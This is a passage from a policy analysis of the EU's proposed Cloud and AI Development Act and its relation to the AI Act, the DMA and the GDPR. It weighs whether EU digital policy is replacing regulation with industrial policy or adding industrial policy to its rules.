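This division avoids regulating the same thing twice, but neither law would address dependence on foreign AI models. The AI Act leaves sovereignty to other laws. Under recital 10 of CADA, a European provider could apparently offer an American model even at level 4, where no foreign company may control the development of the service's software.

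How much this matters would depend on the model. If the provider had downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy, the developer could not take it back. If the provider had licensed a closed model, the developer might withdraw the licence or stop supplying updates, perhaps on its government's orders. The ministry would then have a secure European cloud service but no useful model to run on it.

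The exclusion is also legally weak, because it appears only in the recital. Article 2 defines a cloud service by referring to the cybersecurity directive, which does not mention AI models. An authority could therefore argue that a built-in model is part of the service's software and has to meet the same criteria. Lawmakers should settle this in the article, since governments are likely to buy more and more software with built-in models.

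Public buyers could also take a model's origin into account through the Union added value criteria. These cover innovative AI systems as well as cloud services, so a bidder with a European model could earn a few points. CADA would give the AI Board the new task of advising governments on their cloud and AI strategies. The board is a group of national representatives that helps to apply the AI Act consistently, so the same officials would discuss both how to regulate AI and how to promote it.

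### Replaced, added or put to a new use

The omnibus is the best evidence for techUK's view that building is replacing regulation. The Commission used to present strict rules as one of Europe's strengths, and it has now asked lawmakers to relax two of the EU's best-known laws within a decade of their adoption. But lawmakers have agreed to only one of those requests, mostly by delaying rules, and CADA would add new ones.

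The Commission sees building as an addition to regulation. In the memorandum it calls CADA "consistent" with the DMA, the Data Act and the GDPR, and says that it "reinforces" the aims of the AI Act. The dates support this claim, though any department proposing a law would make it. Within about eight months the Commission opened the cloud investigations, proposed CADA and told Amazon and Microsoft that they should be designated as gatekeepers. EPRS also cites a definition of digital sovereignty from the Commission's Joint Research Centre that has four dimensions: governance and regulation, skills and rights, competitive markets, and secure infrastructure.

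A third view is that the EU regulates as much as before, but now for industrial ends. People who disagree about almost everything else in CADA share this view. Latawiec, whose employer could win contracts under the draft, welcomes it as industrial policy through regulation. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, call CADA a "deliberate effort" to reshape Europe's digital market. Peters objects that it would exclude trusted suppliers because of where they are headquartered and how they are organised.

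When a likely winner and the likely losers describe a law the same way, the description is probably accurate. This one fits the cloud rules well and the DMA to some extent. Henna Virkkunen said in June that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services must operate in markets that "secure Europe's tech sovereignty", according to TechSpot. But the DMA's official purpose is to keep markets fair and open, which would benefit an American challenger as much as a European one.

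Industrial policy does not explain all of the EU's digital rules. The new bans in the AI Act protect people from abuse, whoever makes the software. American companies could use the acceleration zones on the same terms as European ones. The GDPR's main duties have not changed since 2018, when few people in Brussels talked about sovereign clouds.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Jan Penfrat (2026) said in October that CADA represents "everything that's wrong with Europe's current approach" to digital sovereignty, when he announced a commentary he had co-written for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations. The Irish presidency of the Council also sees CADA as typical of that approach but approves of it, and its programme calls the draft "a key pillar", as Karniyevich and Fazlioglu report.

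Another rights organisation, the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, questioned some of the assumptions behind the planned law before the draft appeared. In *EU: Europe's cloud problem is not capacity, it's control*, it urged the Commission to focus on governance instead of expanding infrastructure. The objection is fair if, as seems likely, American companies use most of the new data centres.

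According to Digitalisation World's *EUDCA backs new cloud and AI development act to support Europe's tech ambitions*, the data centre industry association supports the draft because Europe's development depends on access to infrastructure that can grow with demand. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rules alone are enough, since a start-up cannot train a model without computing capacity. But it does not address ARTICLE 19's concern about control, and the association has little reason to do so, because its members also earn rent from hyperscalers.

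The evidence so far best supports the view that the EU is adding industrial policy to its rules and using some of those rules for industrial purposes. That could change in 2027 if the Parliament and the Council weaken the GDPR and postpone the high-risk rules a second time. Those changes would make techUK's view much more convincing, whatever happens to CADA.
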